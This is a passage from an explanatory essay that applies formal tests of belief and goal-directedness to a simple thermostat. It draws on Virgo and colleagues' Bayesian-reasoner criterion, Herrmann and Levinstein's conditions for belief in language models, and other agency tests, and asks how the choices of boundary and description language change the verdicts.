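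A thermostat that pursues no goals might still have beliefs. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) worked out when a machine's states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs about the outside world. An observer assigns a belief to each state and supplies a model of how the outside world changes and affects the machine's sensor. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs always change as Bayes' rule requires, given that model.

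For machines with finitely many states, the requirement is as follows. Whenever a reading *s* can take the machine from state *y* to state *y*′,

P(*h* and *s*, according to *y*) = P(*s*, according to *y*) × P(*h*, according to *y*′)

for every possible condition *h* of the outside world after the reading. In other words, what the machine believes about the world in its new state must be what it should have concluded from the reading.

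The test is easy to apply to a thermostat, though their paper doesn't discuss one. The simple thermostat has one bit of memory and reads the temperature as cold (19 °C or below), middle or hot (21 °C or above).

| State | Belief | After "cold" | After "middle" | After "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | The room touched 19 °C more recently than 21 °C | On | On | Off |
| Off | The room touched 21 °C more recently than 19 °C | On | Off | Off |

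Suppose that in the "on" state the thermostat assigns a probability of 0.1 to a hot reading. For the condition "the room touched 21 °C more recently", the left side of the equation is then 0.1, because the condition is certain to be true after a hot reading. The right side is 0.1 × 1, because the thermostat has moved to the "off" state, where it is certain that the condition is true. The equation also holds in the other cases, so the interpretation is consistent.

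An absurd interpretation also passes the test. Suppose the thermostat believes that the room is either permanently cold or permanently hot. In the "on" state it is certain that the room is cold, and so that a hot reading is impossible. When a hot reading comes, it becomes certain that the room is hot. Virgo and colleagues put no restriction on what a machine believes after a reading it considered impossible, since Bayes' rule doesn't cover that case. Readings contradict this thermostat's beliefs twice in every heating cycle, but it still formally counts as a consistent reasoner. Virgo and colleagues considered consistency the weakest reasonable requirement and suggested several ways to tighten it.

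They acknowledged that many interpretations are possible. A machine's internal workings can rule out some of them but usually can't narrow them to one. McCarthy thought such rival interpretations were rare except in very simple cases, and the thermostat is a very simple case. Even the sensible interpretation in the table would be just as consistent if we labelled the "on" belief "the room still needs heat", because the equation deals with probabilities, not with what the labels mean.

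Every machine has at least a trivial interpretation, on which its beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues proved that some machines have no other kind. These include any finite machine that can get from every state to every other state whatever the input. If a knock has even a tiny chance, at every temperature, of flipping a real thermostat's snap disc either way, then strictly speaking the thermostat has only trivial beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expected that someone could work out a similar requirement for approximate reasoning, which might avoid this problem.

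Reversing the furnace makes no difference to this test, because only the machine's internal workings matter and its beliefs may be false. The test does not make the thermostat an agent. Virgo and colleagues called a machine with such an interpretation a *reasoner*, and suggested that it might deserve to be called an agent if the interpretation also covered deliberate action.

### Conditions from language models

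A test for belief could require more than consistent updating. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for identifying beliefs in large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They were looking for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its text. Such a state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

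| Condition | What it requires | Simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The states are mostly right on questions where the system ought to be right. | Met in a normal room, though not if someone holds a candle under it. |
| Coherence | The states are logically consistent and also cover combinations of sentences, such as "not" and "and". | Consistent, but only an observer forms the combinations. |
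| Uniformity | The same way of reading the states works across different subjects. | Hardly applies: temperature is its only subject. |
| Use | The states guide what the system does. | Met: the bend of the strip works the switch. |

Accuracy matters to Herrmann and Levinstein because true beliefs should help explain why a system succeeds. This holds to a modest degree for the thermostat, which keeps the room comfortable because its strip usually bends as it should.

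Accuracy alone doesn't show that a test detects belief. Researchers had trained *probes*, small programs that use a language model's internal states to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true. Some were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

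There is no comparable test for a thermostat. If the strip shows that the room is too cold, an observer can infer that it is not too hot, and that it is either too cold or OK. These inferences are correct, but the observer makes them. Nobody can give the thermostat a sentence with "not" in it and test whether it handles the negation correctly. Its perfect consistency is therefore no achievement, and the thermostat has none of the richness that Herrmann and Levinstein also wanted.

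Use is the condition that a thermostat meets most convincingly. If someone pushes the strip with a finger, the furnace responds, just as researchers can alter a language model's internal states and see how its output changes. But if someone cuts the wires, the strip still tracks the temperature accurately but no longer controls the furnace, so the thermostat fails one of the two conditions it clearly met.

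Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their conditions for systems that handle sentences about many subjects, so it may be unfair to apply them to a thermostat. Still, the conditions reveal a gap in Virgo and colleagues' test, because a machine can update one belief perfectly without being able to relate it to any other.

### Which choices decide the verdict?

The table gives the results for the thermostat before and after its furnace starts to cool the room.

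| Test | Ordinary furnace | Reversed furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Device, or too close to call | Device: wanting a comfortable room no longer predicts its actions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent with its designers | The same, because the verdict is based on this case |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum score for the goal of comfort | The same score, or its negative |
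| Virgo and colleagues | A consistent reasoner | The same |

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a reasoner need not be an agent. But Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both wanted to know whether a system is directed at a goal, and the thermostat gets the worst possible result on the first test and the best possible result on the second. MacDermott and colleagues measured behaviour only in the circumstances a system normally meets. They suggested that the two tests could be brought closer by changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, which might separate a system's true goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behaviour. The reversed furnace is a change of this kind, and it shows that comfort is not the thermostat's own goal in that sense.

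The choice of system boundary matters most in Kenton and colleagues' test, where including the factory turns a device into an agent. It also matters for beliefs. If the machine is only the one bit of memory, its state is the same whether the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C while the heating is on. Including the strip makes the state differ between those temperatures, and McCarthy's three beliefs about the room then become a consistent interpretation as well.

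The choice of description language affects Orseau and colleagues' test the most. In a programming language with a built-in instruction for keeping a quantity within a band, the thermostat's goal might take 5 bits instead of 30, which would change the odds from a million to one for "device" to 32 to 1 for "agent". The choice of language is much less likely to overturn the maze robot's 160-bit advantage, unless planning takes few bits to describe in that language. Orseau and colleagues accepted that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 paper that cites both theirs and MacDermott and colleagues', takes its title from this dependence on the observer.

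The 2025 theorem about regulators, which allows an observer to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, extends Virgo and colleagues' approach to systems that keep something within limits. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects the approach with a principle from control theory about when a controller must contain a model. Ascribing beliefs in this way still involves choosing an interpretation.

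The result can depend on how long the experiment lasts, even for people. If a furnace starts cooling a house at midnight, the sleeping householder does nothing until morning, so an experimenter who stopped at 3 a.m. would find no more adaptation in the householder than in the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by letting the change last long enough for a system to learn about it. Given that time, the householder will call an electrician, while the installed thermostat will keep following its rule. Over several years, though, its manufacturer may bring out a model that checks which way the temperature moves.
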